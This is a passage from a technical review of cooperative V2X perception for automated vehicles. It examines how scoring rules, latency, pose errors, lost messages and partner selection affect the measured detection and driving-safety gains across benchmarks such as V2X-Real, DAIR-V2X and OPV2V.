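The model that gained 1.6 points had trained on only part of the data, while the published models had trained on all of it, so the contrast between 1.6 and 14.6 doesn't prove that scoring rules can hide most of the benefit. Isolating the effect of the rules would require scoring the same model under both sets of rules, with and without sharing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested their own vehicle alone under the official rules.

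They still think the rules explain much of the difference. A shorter range removes distant objects that only a partner can detect, and the large long-range gains on V2V4Real make this explanation plausible. They also argue that merging the classes dilutes the contribution of pedestrians and trucks, "the two classes on which a second viewpoint helps most".

The published results don't support this second argument. Cars gained the most (24.4 points), so a merged class made up mainly of cars should have shown a larger gain, not a smaller one. The partial training may matter more. With sharing, the partly trained model scored 21.0 on the merged class, lower than the fully trained model's score on any single class (64.8 for cars, 32.7 for trucks and 23.4 for pedestrians).

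### The seventeen-fold advantage

Roadside units might help most where few other vehicles can share data. If so, that would be a good reason to install them before connected cars become common. To test this on V2X-Real, Zhao and colleagues measured how much a roadside unit added in frames where one was within 70 m of the ego vehicle. In the validation data, it added 3.4 points in the 123 frames with no other connected vehicle in range and 0.2 points in the 185 frames with at least one, an apparent seventeen-fold advantage.

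However, the frames differed in more than the number of partners. In frames with no other connected vehicle, objects were on average 41.9 m away and 37% were beyond 50 m. In the other frames, the average was 29.7 m and 11% were beyond 50 m. The roadside unit may simply have helped more with distant objects. Also, no scene contributed frames of both kinds, so a difference between streets could look like an effect of the number of partners.

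The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the smaller gain, because 0.2 is so close to zero. If that gain had been 0.4 points, the ratio would have been 8.5.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on the test data, which cover more scenes, and then on only the one test scene that had frames of both kinds. The table gives the roadside unit's gain in points, with the percentage increase in brackets.

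| Frames and model | No other connected vehicle | At least one | Ratio in points | Ratio in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, partly trained | 3.4 (47%) | 0.2 | About 17 | – |
| Test, partly trained | 5.9 (17.5%) | 1.8 (10.5%) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| One test scene, partly trained | 4.0 (23%) | 2.3 (11%) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Test, fully trained | 3.8 (7.1%) | 0.5 (1.8%) | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| One test scene, fully trained | (12.9%) | (8.3%) | – | 1.6 |

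Zhao and colleagues write that no result on the test data exceeds four-fold, but their table includes a ratio of 7.6. Like the original ratio of 17, it is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a very small gain, in this case 0.5 points. The ratios within one scene, between 1.6 and 2.1, are the most believable, but even these come from fewer than 80 frames of each kind. All of the ratios were also calculated with the merged class and shorter range. A roadside unit may well help more when there are no other partners, but there are too few data to estimate how much more.

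For the partly trained model, matching the scenes lowers the ratio from 3.3 to 1.7 in points but raises it from 1.7 to 2.1 in percentages, because the starting scores differ. Across the test data, the percentages imply that the system without the roadside unit scored about 34 in frames with no other connected vehicle and about 17 in the rest. The same gain in points was therefore a much smaller percentage gain where there was no other vehicle. In the matched scene, the starting scores were closer, at about 17 and 21. A paper could therefore report from the same runs that matching the scenes lowers the ratio or raises it, depending on whether it gave only points or only percentages.

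### How often a partner is there

The average gain also depends on how often the ego vehicle has a partner in range. In the V2X-Real validation data, the ego vehicle has between zero and three partners within 70 m. It has none in 27% of the 717 frames, and a roadside unit is in range in only 43%. If sharing added 10 points in every frame with a partner, the average gain over all frames would be about 7.

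The test data are very different from the validation data. Of 1,253 test frames, 7 have no partner, 351 have one and 895 have two or more. The system scored 38.5 mAP with one partner and 41.3 with two or more. Zhao and colleagues didn't record the communication range for this count, so some of the difference may come from how they counted. Still, two researchers using the same dataset and system could report different gains because they tested on different parts of the dataset.

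### Which objects count

Most benchmarks combine the labels from all participants and keep the objects whose centres fall within the ego vehicle's test area, as Wang and colleagues did with Long-SCOPE. This rule can greatly affect the measured gain. Suppose a car has 100 vehicles around it, 70 visible to it and 30 visible only to a partner. The car finds 56 of the 70 alone, and with sharing it finds 60 of them plus 21 of the other 30. The share of vehicles found rises from 56% to 81% if all 100 are counted, but only from 80% to 86% if the count is limited to the 70 the car can see.

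Sharing raises recall from 56% to 81% (25 points) if all 100 vehicles count, but from 80% to 86% (6 points) if only the 70 visible ones do. If counting only visible vehicles were done carelessly, the 21 hidden vehicles that the car correctly found would even count as false alarms.

Liao and colleagues scored the same detectors on two sets of objects in the TUMTraf V2X data from a German intersection. They first counted every labelled object visible to a roadside camera, then dropped those outside the view of the car's front camera or completely hidden from it. The table gives mAP for the car alone and then with sharing.

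| Sensors | All objects the roadside camera can see | Gain | Only objects the car can see | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 16.85 → 33.00 | 16.15 | 28.56 → 54.11 | 25.55 |
| LiDAR | 25.12 → 38.53 | 13.41 | 56.98 → 67.49 | 10.51 |
| Both | 34.90 → 46.35 | 11.45 | 61.92 → 71.11 | 9.19 |

Excluding objects the car can't see makes the gain smaller with LiDAR, as in the example, but larger with cameras alone. The gain may grow with cameras because they measure distance poorly, so the roadside data can correct the positions of objects the car has already seen.

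The matching threshold has an even larger effect on the scores. Zimmer and colleagues report a score of 76.40 for the car alone with both sensors, but they accept detections with an IoU of only 0.1. Liao and colleagues require 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for bicycles and 0.3 for pedestrians, which is a large part of why their score for the car alone is 34.90.

Counting every object that any partner can see is the better way to measure how much sharing adds to a car's awareness. Counting only the objects the car itself can see tests whether sharing also improves its view of them. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so it is worth reporting both.

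### What the vehicle alone is compared with

The cooperative gain also depends on how researchers obtain the score for the vehicle alone. The easiest way is to take the cooperative system and switch off the partners' data, as Zhao and colleagues did on V2X-Sim. But a network trained with partners' data may rely on it and do worse alone than one trained only on the vehicle's data, which would make the measured gain too large. However, *DI-V2X* found that its cooperative model, tested with only the vehicle's data, was competitive with a model trained on that data alone.

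A fairer approach is to train a separate detector for the ego vehicle, as *Transfer Your Perspective* (2025) does using only that vehicle's own labels. Training on the combined labels instead teaches the detector to report objects its sensors may not have recorded at all. That may lead it to report objects without sensor evidence, which would add false alarms.

Two papers report different gains from late fusion on V2V4Real at the same threshold. Late fusion raises the vehicle's AP from 46 to 67 in *Transfer Your Perspective*, a gain of 21 points, but from 41.6 to 55.0 in *CoST*, a gain of 13.4. The papers also rank the methods differently. Late fusion is the best of the four tested in *Transfer Your Perspective*, 6 points ahead of V2X-ViT, while in *CoST* it trails V2X-ViT by 11.2. The training labels might explain some of this, but other training details probably differ too.

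It also helps to know how well the partner does alone. On V2X-Seq, Wan and colleagues compared a car, a roadside unit and the two together. They measured car detection with AP and car tracking with AMOTA, a score lowered by missed objects, false alarms and switched identities.

| | Vehicle alone | Roadside unit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AP) | 62.1 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Tracking (AMOTA) | 58.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

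Compared with the vehicle alone, sharing adds 3.8 points to detection and 19.9 to tracking. Compared with the roadside unit alone, it adds 2.4 points to detection and nothing to tracking. The car benefits a great deal from the roadside unit's tracks, but adding its own tracks to them doesn't improve the score.

### A high score without a large gain

Papers that propose a new fusion method usually emphasise its score with sharing. *ViCo3D* shows why this can be misleading. Two systems can reach the same score even if one of them gets most of it from a good detector on the car and the other gets more from its partners. The paper therefore reports each method's score alone, its score with sharing and the difference. These are its results on DAIR-V2X:

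| Method | Alone, IoU 0.5 | Shared | Gain | Alone, IoU 0.7 | Shared | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2comm | 68.0 | 78.9 | 10.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 7.2 |
| INSTINCT | 71.6 | 78.4 | 6.9 | 63.7 | 69.4 | 5.7 |
| DI-V2X | 69.8 | 77.9 | 8.1 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 6.3 |
| ViCo3D | 69.8 | 82.8 | 13.0 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 8.7 |

At a threshold of 0.7, INSTINCT scores 4.7 points higher than Where2comm when both use sharing and 6.2 points higher when neither does. Its advantage comes from its better detector, and sharing improves its score less than it improves Where2comm's.

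ViCo3D has both the highest shared score and the largest gain. Its encoder converts each LiDAR scan into an overhead image and analyses it with DINOv2, a vision model that learned general visual features from a very large set of photographs. It then merges DINOv2's features with ordinary LiDAR features before sharing them. The paper attributes the large gain to the greater variety of these features, which helps each partner contribute different information.

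DINOv2 can explain only a small part of the gain at a threshold of 0.5. Without it, the system still scores 81.6 with sharing, about 12 points more than a plain PointPillars detector on the car alone. The methods in the table also use different detection heads (the final part of the network, which produces the boxes). The system's gain is 2.1 points larger than Where2comm's, but some of that difference could be chance because the paper reports no repeated runs.

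A large gain can also be misleading, because a method's gain is larger if it performs worse alone. When no partner is in range, as in 27% of the V2X-Real validation frames, the car has only its own detector. INSTINCT would then be the best of the four methods. The solo score, shared score and gain together are much more useful than either the shared score or the gain by itself.

### What a fair comparison must report

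Zhao and colleagues recommend using each benchmark's official rules, reporting every class separately, testing with partners removed, controlling for differences between scenes, and retraining published methods under a stated schedule. They also recommend treating results from clean, crowded simulations as upper limits. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a study should report:

- the score for the vehicle alone, from a detector trained to work alone with the same data and effort as the cooperative system
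- the score for each partner alone, and for the full system with each kind of partner removed
- the gain in points as well as the scores behind it, so that readers can work out percentages themselves
- the test area, the matching threshold and whose labels count
- separate results for each class and distance, and for objects hidden from the ego vehicle
- the number of frames with zero, one or more partners, and the communication range used to count them
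- the spread over several training runs
- the delay and pose errors in the test, including errors in the roadside unit's pose

Papers vary a lot in the delay and pose errors they include. *mmCooper* (2025) includes a delay of 100 ms, position errors of 0.2 m and heading errors of 0.2 degrees in its main comparison, while the 94.8 AP on V2X-Sim was measured with perfect poses assumed. A gain measured under one set of conditions is weak evidence of the gain under the other.

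Official benchmarks make only some of this easier. V2X-Real publishes its test area, a score for the vehicle alone and results for each class. It also has a version with only the two cars, in which V2X-ViT raises mAP from 22.5 to 37.3, a gain of 14.8 points. The gain with roadside units included is almost the same, at 14.6 points. Comparing these gains doesn't show what the roadside units contribute, because Xiang and colleagues added extra scenes from other streets to the version with only cars. Measuring that contribution would require removing the units from the original scenes and running the test again.

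## When does sharing make perception worse?

Sharing makes perception worse when a vehicle scores lower with shared data than it does alone. Suppose a vehicle scores 60 AP (average precision) alone and 75 with accurate shared data. If delays lower the shared score to 65, sharing still adds 5 points, but if they lower it to 55, the vehicle does 5 points worse than it would alone. Papers often report only how far a fault lowers the shared score (10 or 20 points here), so readers can't tell whether sharing still helps.

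### How small errors spoil a detection

Suppose a car is moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a partner's report of its position is 200 ms old. By the time the ego vehicle uses the report, the car has moved 3 m. If the car's length is L = 4.5 m and its reported box is d = 3 m too far back, then

IoU = (L − d) / (L + d) = (4.5 − 3) / (4.5 + 3) = 0.2

The partner's detection was correct when made, but at an IoU threshold of 0.5 it now counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The report can be at most 100 ms old to pass at that threshold, and at most about 50 ms old to pass at 0.7. A walking pedestrian moves only 0.3 m in 200 ms, but that lowers the IoU of a box 0.6 m square to 0.33, which also fails at both thresholds.

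An old box can also corrupt the ego vehicle's own detections. In late fusion, the software compares the old box with the ego vehicle's box for the same car. If the overlap is too small to count as a match, both boxes stay, and a ghost car appears 3 m behind the real one. If the boxes match, the software keeps the one with the higher confidence score, which may be the old one.

An error in a partner's heading causes a position error that grows with distance. If the heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 m from the partner shifts sideways by 50 × tan 1° = 0.87 m. That is more than the width of a pedestrian, so the reported box and the true box don't overlap. For a car, the IoU falls to 0.35 if the car points towards the partner, because the shift is across its 1.8 m width, but only to 0.68 if it is side-on, because the shift is along its length.

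Delay misplaces only moving objects, provided the system accounts for the ego vehicle's own movement, whereas a pose error misplaces parked cars too.

### Errors that sharing adds or fails to fix

Some mistakes come from the partners' detectors or from the fusion itself. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared a vehicle's detections with and without sharing in the same scenes and divided the errors into two groups:

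- Misleading errors are those where the vehicle was right alone and sharing made it wrong.
- Miscorrected errors are those where the vehicle was wrong alone and sharing failed to fix the mistake.

Each group contains misses (no box overlaps the object), misplaced boxes (the best overlap is an IoU of 0.5 or less) and false alarms (the box overlaps no real object). Miscorrected errors limit the gain from sharing, but only misleading errors make perception worse than it would be without sharing.

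The table shows the average number of errors per frame in simulated OPV2V data, summed over the three error types in each group. In the mixed tests, some participants had LiDAR and others had cameras.

| System | LiDAR, misleading | LiDAR, miscorrected | Cameras, misleading | Cameras, miscorrected | Mixed, misleading | Mixed, miscorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.0 | 1.5 | – | – | – | – |
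| Late fusion | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| F-Cooper | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| DiscoNet | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| AttFusion | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 |

In every row, most errors are ones that sharing failed to fix. Sharing almost never erased an object that the vehicle had detected correctly (at most 0.1 per frame). It did harm by misplacing boxes and creating false alarms, especially in late fusion with cameras, which added 2.0 misplaced boxes and 2.5 false alarms per frame. Across all the systems, misplaced boxes were more than twice as common as misses, which is consistent with cameras' difficulty in judging distance.

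AP ranged from 87 to 96 with LiDAR, from 68 to 89 with mixed sensors and from 49 to 73 with cameras. When all participants had the same type of sensor, sharing beat the vehicle alone. With mixed sensors, sharing always beat a single vehicle with cameras, but with some fusion methods it scored lower than a single vehicle with LiDAR. This doesn't quite prove that partners with cameras harm a car with LiDAR, because the researchers assigned the ego vehicle a camera or a LiDAR at random in each trial. Some of the lower mixed scores may come from trials where the ego vehicle had only cameras.

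Guo and colleagues also compared types of partner on another simulated dataset, V2XSet, using LiDAR. Either partner improved on the results of the vehicle alone. Another vehicle helped more than a roadside unit in intermediate and late fusion, but less in early fusion. With either partner, the number of errors rose from the 0–30 m band to the 30–50 m band and again in the 50–100 m band. These are total counts, and a full ring from 50 to 100 m covers about eight times the area of a circle with a 30 m radius, so part of the increase may come from there being more objects.

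### An early near-null result

*TruPercept* (Hurl, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), which predates most current datasets, tested late fusion in ordinary simulated traffic and found almost no benefit. The data covered about 700 seconds of urban driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, recorded at one frame per second from the ego vehicle and every vehicle within 100 m. Each vehicle ran the same detector and shared its boxes.

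Their system also estimated how reliable each report was. Every vehicle compared the boxes it received with its own detections, and the system gave that comparison more weight if the vehicle's LiDAR had many points inside the box. Hurl and colleagues tried three ways of using these comparisons, plus a simpler method that only corrected positions. The table gives AP for all objects up to 140 m away in a 90-degree view ahead, including completely hidden ones.

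| Method | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 36.3 | 57.3 |
| Weighted average of opinions | 31.5 | 54.0 |
| Opinions added or subtracted as votes | 32.8 | 55.0 |
| Own detections first, others only where the vehicle sees little | 36.7 | 58.5 |
| Own detections only, moved to the nearest vehicle's estimate | 37.8 | 61.0 |

The first two methods made detection worse. The third gained 0.4 points for cars and 1.2 for pedestrians, which Hurl and colleagues didn't consider a meaningful improvement. They suggest that misaligned data and false alarms from the other vehicles cancelled out the benefit. The weaker methods had much lower precision than the vehicle alone, which supports the false-alarm explanation.

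The best method kept only objects that the ego vehicle had already found, and copied each object's position and heading from the vehicle closest to it. This raised AP by up to 5 points in one group of pedestrians, but it can't reveal a pedestrian hidden from the ego vehicle by a van.

Later work found much larger gains, even from late fusion, which added 31.4 points beyond 50 m on V2V4Real. That test counted vehicles in every direction, so there was more to gain than in a forward view. Researchers also moved towards intermediate fusion, which relies less on each partner's final detections. But the problem Hurl and colleagues identified remains, as late fusion lowered AP in two later studies on DAIR-V2X.

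### How late shared data arrives

*V2X-ReaLO* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the V2X-Real team, measured delays on working equipment by sending data between computers over Wi-Fi, timing the round trip and halving it. The last column of the table is the capacity needed to send ten messages of each size per second.

| What the partner sends | Size | Network delay | Capacity needed |
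|---|---|---|---|
| Finished detections | 3.6 KB | 10 ms | 0.3 Mbit/s |
| Features, compressed 64 times | 391 KB | 14 ms | 31 Mbit/s |
| Features, compressed 32 times | 840 KB | 42 ms | 67 Mbit/s |
| Features, compressed 8 times | 3.1 MB | 97 ms | 250 Mbit/s |
| Raw LiDAR points | 3.7 MB | 144 ms | 300 Mbit/s |
| Uncompressed features | 25 MB | 511 ms | 2,000 Mbit/s |

Processing also adds delay. Running the detector took 44 ms with late fusion, 81 ms with early fusion and 118 ms with V2X-ViT. V2X-ViT is therefore too slow for a LiDAR that produces a new frame every 100 ms. Copying features out of the graphics processor, which simulations usually ignore, added about 19 ms. The network and processing delays total 225 ms with early fusion, during which a car at 15 m/s moves 3.4 m, and 54 ms with late fusion, during which it moves 0.8 m.

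Wi-Fi between two computers is much faster than the radios made for vehicles. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) put commercial C-V2X radios on three cars and at an intersection. Sending 59.5 KB took 298 ms, or about 1.6 megabits per second. At that rate, the 840 KB of compressed features would take over four seconds. V2VNet, which shares 10 MB per partner, took more than a minute to send one frame. A list of finished detections would arrive in about 20 ms.

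### Real recordings where the vehicle did better alone

Xiang and colleagues tested how such delays affect detection by replaying their recordings of real roads at normal speed with the measured Wi-Fi delays added. They compared this with the usual offline test, in which all the data are synchronised. The table gives results for two cars sharing data, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Method | mAP, offline | mAP, real time | Pedestrian AP, offline | Pedestrian AP, real time |
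|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | – | 21.4 | – | 12.7 |
| Late fusion | 22.8 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Early fusion | 28.5 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 8.3 |
| F-Cooper | 32.1 | 25.6 | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| AttFuse | 33.5 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| V2X-ViT | 39.8 | 26.6 | 19.3 | 9.1 |

In real time, late fusion scored 4.8 points below the vehicle alone, and early fusion scored 3.9 points below it. The intermediate methods still helped overall, but less than they did offline. V2X-ViT had the highest offline score but lost 13.2 points in real time, probably because it is so slow.

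All five methods detected pedestrians worse than the vehicle alone, although four of them had beaten its AP of 12.7 offline. Relying on offline results could therefore lead to sharing that makes pedestrians harder to detect. Some pedestrians may have been detected but placed a few tens of centimetres off, which would still be useful to a driver. But pedestrian AP also fell for all five methods at the looser threshold of 0.3, from 24.7 to between 17.4 and 21.7.

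Sharing with roadside units worked better than sharing with moving cars. With roadside units, all five methods raised mAP, from 22.3 to between 24.1 and 30.3. A roadside unit doesn't move, so its own position stays correct however late its data arrive. Even so, pedestrian AP at the 0.5 threshold rose by at most 0.6 points, and F-Cooper and V2X-ViT lowered it by more than 4 points.

Sharing also lowered some scores in the main comparison of *mmCooper*, which included a 100 ms delay and small pose errors. On DAIR-V2X, six of the nine sharing methods scored below the vehicle alone at an IoU threshold of 0.7, with late fusion 9.1 points lower (34.5 against 43.6). At a threshold of 0.5, only one of the nine scored below the vehicle alone, so most of the lost detections were roughly in the right place. On V2V4Real, late fusion scored below the vehicle alone at both thresholds, by 6.9 and 3.6 points.

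The paper also tests position error and delay separately. These are AP scores on DAIR-V2X at a threshold of 0.7:

| Method | No added fault | Position error, 0.4 m | Delay, 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| DiscoNet | 46.9 | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| V2X-ViT | 46.1 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Where2comm | 52.3 | 47.0 | 45.3 |
| mmCooper | 56.1 | 47.7 | 50.8 |

The delay lowers DiscoNet's score by only 5.3 points, but that is enough to put it below the vehicle alone. On the simulated OPV2V data, the same delay lowers V2X-ViT's score by 27.5 points, but sharing still helps slightly, with a score of 50.3 against 48.7 for the vehicle alone.

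### What the faults did to driving

Guo and colleagues also connected four sharing systems to an automated driving system in the CARLA simulator. They excluded routes where the car crashed or broke a rule even with perfect perception, which left 19 routes, judging by their percentages. A new roadside unit appeared 12 m ahead of the car every five seconds, so the car always had a sharing partner nearby.

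Separate tests either delayed the partner's data by 500 to 1,000 ms or added errors of up to 0.6 m along each axis to the partner's position and up to 0.6 degrees to its heading. The driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| System | Score, no fault | Score, delay | Score, pose error | Routes with a collision (no fault, delay, pose error) |
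|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 5, 6, 8 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 5, 7, 6 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 6, 6, 8 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 5, 8, 5 |

Without faults, sharing raised the average score by 9.1 points. Delay reduced that gain to 1.0 point, and pose error reduced it to about half a point. Sharing lowered the score for early fusion and F-Cooper with pose errors, and for V2X-ViT with delay. In the other five combinations of system and fault, sharing still helped, but less than without faults. The collision counts are too small to rank the systems, since a single crash changes a system's collision rate by more than 5 percentage points.

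The delays in this test are much longer than most measured over Wi-Fi, but realistic for systems that send features over C-V2X. The pose errors are fairly small. At 50 m, a heading error of 0.6 degrees shifts an object by about half a metre.

Delay mostly increased missed objects, and pose error mostly increased misplaced ones. On routes that ended in a violation, early fusion missed an average of 2.8 objects that the vehicle would have detected alone, and 21.7 with delay. These counts cover the last ten seconds of each route and can include the same object many times.

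Guo and colleagues then used logistic regression to test which errors were associated with violations. With pose errors, each additional misplaced box on an object the vehicle had located correctly on its own was associated with 16.9% higher odds of a violation, compared with 13.7% with delay. Without faults, only misplaced boxes that sharing had failed to correct were significantly associated with violations, at 1.9% higher odds per error. Difficult traffic could cause both more errors and more violations, so these results don't prove that the errors caused the violations.

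Two of the collisions show how this can happen. In one, a vehicle was approaching an intersection. The car slowed down when it learned about the vehicle early, but when the data was delayed, it missed the vehicle and hit it. In the other, a pedestrian was crossing from behind an obstruction. The car detected the pedestrian in advance and stopped when the data was accurate, but a pose error made it misjudge the pedestrian's position and brake too late. Guo and colleagues class this as a misleading error, which implies that the car's own sensors had located the pedestrian correctly by then.

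### Correcting poses and misplaced boxes

Software can correct a partner's pose by lining up objects that both participants detect, as in the V2X-Seq study of hidden pedestrians. The same correction also corrects the position of a pedestrian whom only the partner can see. This works poorly when the participants detect few of the same objects, as may happen when a large truck blocks most of the view between them.

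Late fusion needs pose correction most. In *NegoCollab* (2025), late fusion was generally the best choice when positions were exact, but in one test its AP fell from 87.3 to 27.8 as the position error increased. Methods that merge features lost less accuracy. In the drone recordings of V2U4Real, Li and colleagues traced misplaced boxes mainly to localisation noise. The boxes from CoAlign, which corrects poses before it merges features, lined up best with the true positions.

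*Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) estimates pose corrections from maps that participants already exchange to decide which features to send, so the correction needs no extra data. In tests on V2X-Real with added errors of up to 1 m and 1 degree, it kept an AP of 65.7, compared with 61.4 for CoAlign. In the audit's simulated pose-noise test, however, pose correction added only about one point.

Another option is to correct each box separately. *mmCooper* examines the merged features around each box it receives, discards the box if the evidence is weak and otherwise shifts it to fit. On DAIR-V2X, with the faults in the main comparison, the full system scores 48.3 at a threshold of 0.7. It scores 44.3 without the box correction, and the vehicle alone scores 43.6, so the correction accounts for 4.0 of the 4.7 points gained. The correction depends on finding evidence near the box, so it should help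 least with objects that only the partner can see.

### Compensating for delay and lost messages

The simplest remedy for delay is to move each reported object forward along its path. Standard messages can carry the necessary data, so even late fusion can do this. For the car at 15 m/s, the software moves the box forward by 3 m to correct for a 200 ms delay. If the car starts braking at 7 m/s² just after the measurement, the corrected position is wrong by only ½ × 7 × 0.2² = 0.14 m. With a one-second delay, the error would be 3.5 m. Prediction also can't show a pedestrian who stepped into view after the partner's last scan.

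In *CoopTrack* (2025), a 500 ms delay in the roadside data lowered mAP by 15.3% and AMOTA, the tracking score, by 31.8%. When the network learned to predict an object's current features from its earlier ones, these losses fell by at least three-quarters, to 3.8% and 6.8%.

*Robust Real-time Multi-vehicle Collaboration on Asynchronous Sensors* (2023) predicts the movement of occupied areas instead of separate objects. In tests that included real vehicles, this method was up to 14% more accurate than earlier systems and added only 8.5 ms of processing. On V2V4Real, *CoST* also tolerated delays of up to 500 ms much better than early or late fusion.

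Delay matters more for moving traffic than some results suggest. In *CoopOcc* (2026), a one-second delay lowers the main score only from 62.8 to 60.3. The system labels every small block of space around the vehicle, including roads and buildings, which don't move. The largest pose error, which also affects roads and buildings, lowers the score to 58.5.

A lost message should do less harm than a late one, because the vehicle can fall back on its own sensors. It loses the benefit of sharing but needn't do worse than it would alone, provided its perception model also works well without partners' data. Losses are common on real radios. When Wu and colleagues shrank the data enough for C-V2X to carry, 38% of packets still went missing. Ren, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving*, fill such gaps by predicting the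 missing features from earlier messages. Averaged over different loss rates, their system beat the vehicle alone by about 12% on DAIR-V2X and 14% on two simulated datasets. *Assemble the Puzzle* lost only 0.6 points of AP when 30% of its feature packets went missing.

### Ignoring partners that don't help

When radio capacity is limited, adding a partner can make perception worse, because the partner uses capacity even if it has nothing useful to add. *SmartCooper* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2024) shows this with cameras in simulation. With unlimited capacity, the accuracy score rises with every vehicle, from 25.2 for one to 67.3 for four. With limited capacity, it peaks at 65.6 with three vehicles and falls to 64.2 with four, which is still 39.0 points higher than for one vehicle alone.

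One remedy is to discard data from distant partners that reveal little new area. This raised the accuracy score by 0.2 to 1.4 points and cut bandwidth use by at least 23%. The bandwidth saving matters more than the small accuracy gain because it leaves capacity for other vehicles.

Adding partners can make perception worse when they share data over real C-V2X radios. Wu and colleagues compared sharing methods at the radio speeds they had measured, scoring car detection at an IoU threshold of 0.3. Single vehicles scored between 34 and 38. V2VNet scored 43 with only the roadside unit as a partner, but 32 when two other cars were added, because each partner had to wait longer to send its data. The loss isn't consistent, since V2VNet was about level with the single vehicles at a threshold of 0.5.

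Sending less data avoided the problem. CoSDH shares only the regions the ego vehicle needs, using under 60 kilobytes per partner. It scored 57 with the roadside unit and 75 with all three partners, compared with 81 when network capacity was unlimited. A better detector on the car could achieve much of the same improvement. BEVFusion, a newer detector, scored 78 on a single vehicle when its detections were evaluated in a top-down view, although the two tests may not be directly comparable.

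Choosing which partners to ignore can also make perception worse. In the audit, the two trust filters did far more harm than the corrupted partner because they mostly threw away good data.

Filters are still necessary because a partner may send false data, by fault or on purpose. When Hurl and colleagues made 10% of vehicles report a non-existent car and pedestrian directly ahead of the ego vehicle, accuracy fell significantly. Their system gave these attackers an average trust value of 0.13, compared with 0.27 for honest vehicles. But it gave 0.25 to vehicles that randomly dropped some detections and invented others, so it could barely distinguish a faulty partner from a good one. A check against the ego vehicle's own LiDAR worked better in one staged scene. If laser pulses pass through the place where a partner reports a car, the car can't be there. The check removed an invented car from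 the road ahead and kept a real pedestrian who was hidden behind a truck. But it can't test reports about the area behind the truck, where the ego vehicle has no measurements.

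## Does better detection prevent collisions?

Better detection can prevent a collision, but a higher AP doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. AP gives a parked car on a side street the same weight as a cyclist about to cross in front of the vehicle. An extra detection helps only if the object's path is about to cross the vehicle's, and if the information arrives in time and changes what the vehicle does. For example, detecting a pedestrian just beyond a red light makes no difference if the car was already going to stop at the light.

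Most of the evidence comes from closed-loop tests in simulators, where the vehicle's detections control its driving and researchers can count the collisions.

### How a detection becomes a braking decision

In *CoPEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2022) looked for a simulated scenario in which shared data would make a difference to Apollo, an automated driving system. They explored about 30 scenarios and chose one with a pedestrian behind a parked truck. Apollo drove cautiously enough to cope with most of the variations they tried, so they adjusted the speeds and timing until the blocked view mattered. They considered only roadside sensor positions that helped overcome the occlusion.

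In the final version, the car travels at about 10 m/s and the pedestrian starts walking when it is 20 m away. Without braking, the car would hit the pedestrian about two seconds later. With the half-second reaction and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, the car needs 12 m to stop, which leaves 8 m to spare. A warning that arrives half a second after the pedestrian starts walking is therefore early enough to prevent the collision. If the warning arrives after a full second, the car still hits the pedestrian, but at about 20 km/h instead of 36 km/h.

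Detection scores predict collisions to some extent. In an earlier closed-loop simulation, Liao and colleagues compared single-vehicle detectors and found a correlation of 0.70 between mAP and the collision rate, so mAP accounted for about half of the variation in collisions (0.70² = 0.49). The correlation rose to 0.93 for a score they designed themselves, which also penalises boxes that are too far away or fail to cover the whole object.

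In one test, researchers retrained SparseDrive, a system that detects objects and plans a path, to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its overall detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, but the collision rate of its planned paths fell by 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. The test used recorded traffic, which can't react to the car, and no shared sensor data.

### AutoCast and Coopernaut

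The simulations with the most dramatic results are built around a hidden vehicle. AutoCast and Coopernaut, two systems with some of the same developers, use the same three situations from NHTSA's catalogue of typical events before a crash:

- **Overtaking:** A truck blocks the lane, so the car has to move into the oncoming lane, which the truck hides.
- **Left turn:** A truck waiting to turn the other way hides the oncoming traffic.
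- **Red-light violation:** A vehicle runs a red light from the side, hidden by traffic waiting to turn.

In each one, the hidden vehicle has no radio and is on course to hit the ego vehicle or narrowly miss it.

AutoCast sends the LiDAR points of individual objects. The connected vehicles first exchange their planned paths. Each then works out which of the objects it can see are hidden from the others and relevant to their paths, and the system gives those objects priority. Qiu and colleagues tested 24 combinations of speed and timing for each scenario, with the hidden vehicle travelling at 20 to 40 km/h. They counted a near miss when the vehicles passed within 2 m of each other. The results in light traffic were:

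| Scenario | Vehicle alone: crashes | Near misses | Deadlocks | With AutoCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | About 5% | About 20% | About 55% | About 5% near misses |
| Left turn | 17% | 17% | None | No crashes or near misses |
| Red-light violation | 75% | 25% | None | A few near misses |

In the overtaking scenario, 5% is only about one run in 24. Sharing mainly helped the car get past the truck, since both vehicles usually stopped and stayed stuck without it. The safety benefit was largest in the red-light scenario, where the vehicle without sharing never had time to react and three-quarters of the runs ended in a crash.

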